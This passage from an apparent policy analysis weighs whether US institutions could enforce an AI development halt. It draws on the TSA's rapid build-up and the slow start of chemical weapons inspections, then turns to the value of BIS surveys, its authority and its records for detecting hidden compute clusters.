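Airport security is the best evidence that the government could build these institutions after a catastrophe. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and the agency hired more than 40,000 screeners within a year. Inspectors for an AI halt would be harder to hire. A recruit can learn to operate an X-ray machine in a few weeks, but few people can tell from a computing cluster's records whether it is training a forbidden model, and AI companies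 pay those people several times a federal salary.

The chemical inspections show how slowly inspections can start without a crisis. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it (Federal Register, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, 2006). Congress took about 18 months to pass the implementing law, and the Commerce Department took another 14 to issue its rules, on 30 December 1999 (Federal Register, 1999). The first inspection followed five months later. Most of the delay was therefore legal and political, and a frightened Congress could shorten it a great deal. The OPCW was ready sooner because a preparatory commission had spent four years setting it up and training inspectors.

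These cases suggest that existing institutions would make little difference to whether the leading developers stopped in the first week. They would matter much more from about the second month, when officials would have to find smaller developers, answer legal challenges and check that the leaders were still complying. A survey BIS had prepared in advance could produce answers about 74 days sooner than one sent at the pace of 2024. In that time, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish two training runs of 10^26 operations.

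Some of these institutions would be harder to replace than others. The government could find others to test models, including NSA staff and private groups such as METR. It would have more trouble replacing BIS, which already has legal authority to question companies, contacts at the chip suppliers and experience with foreign inspectors.

Records would be hardest to recreate after a halt began. Companies would then have a strong reason to lie about their chips, and the government would have no earlier answers to check the new ones against.
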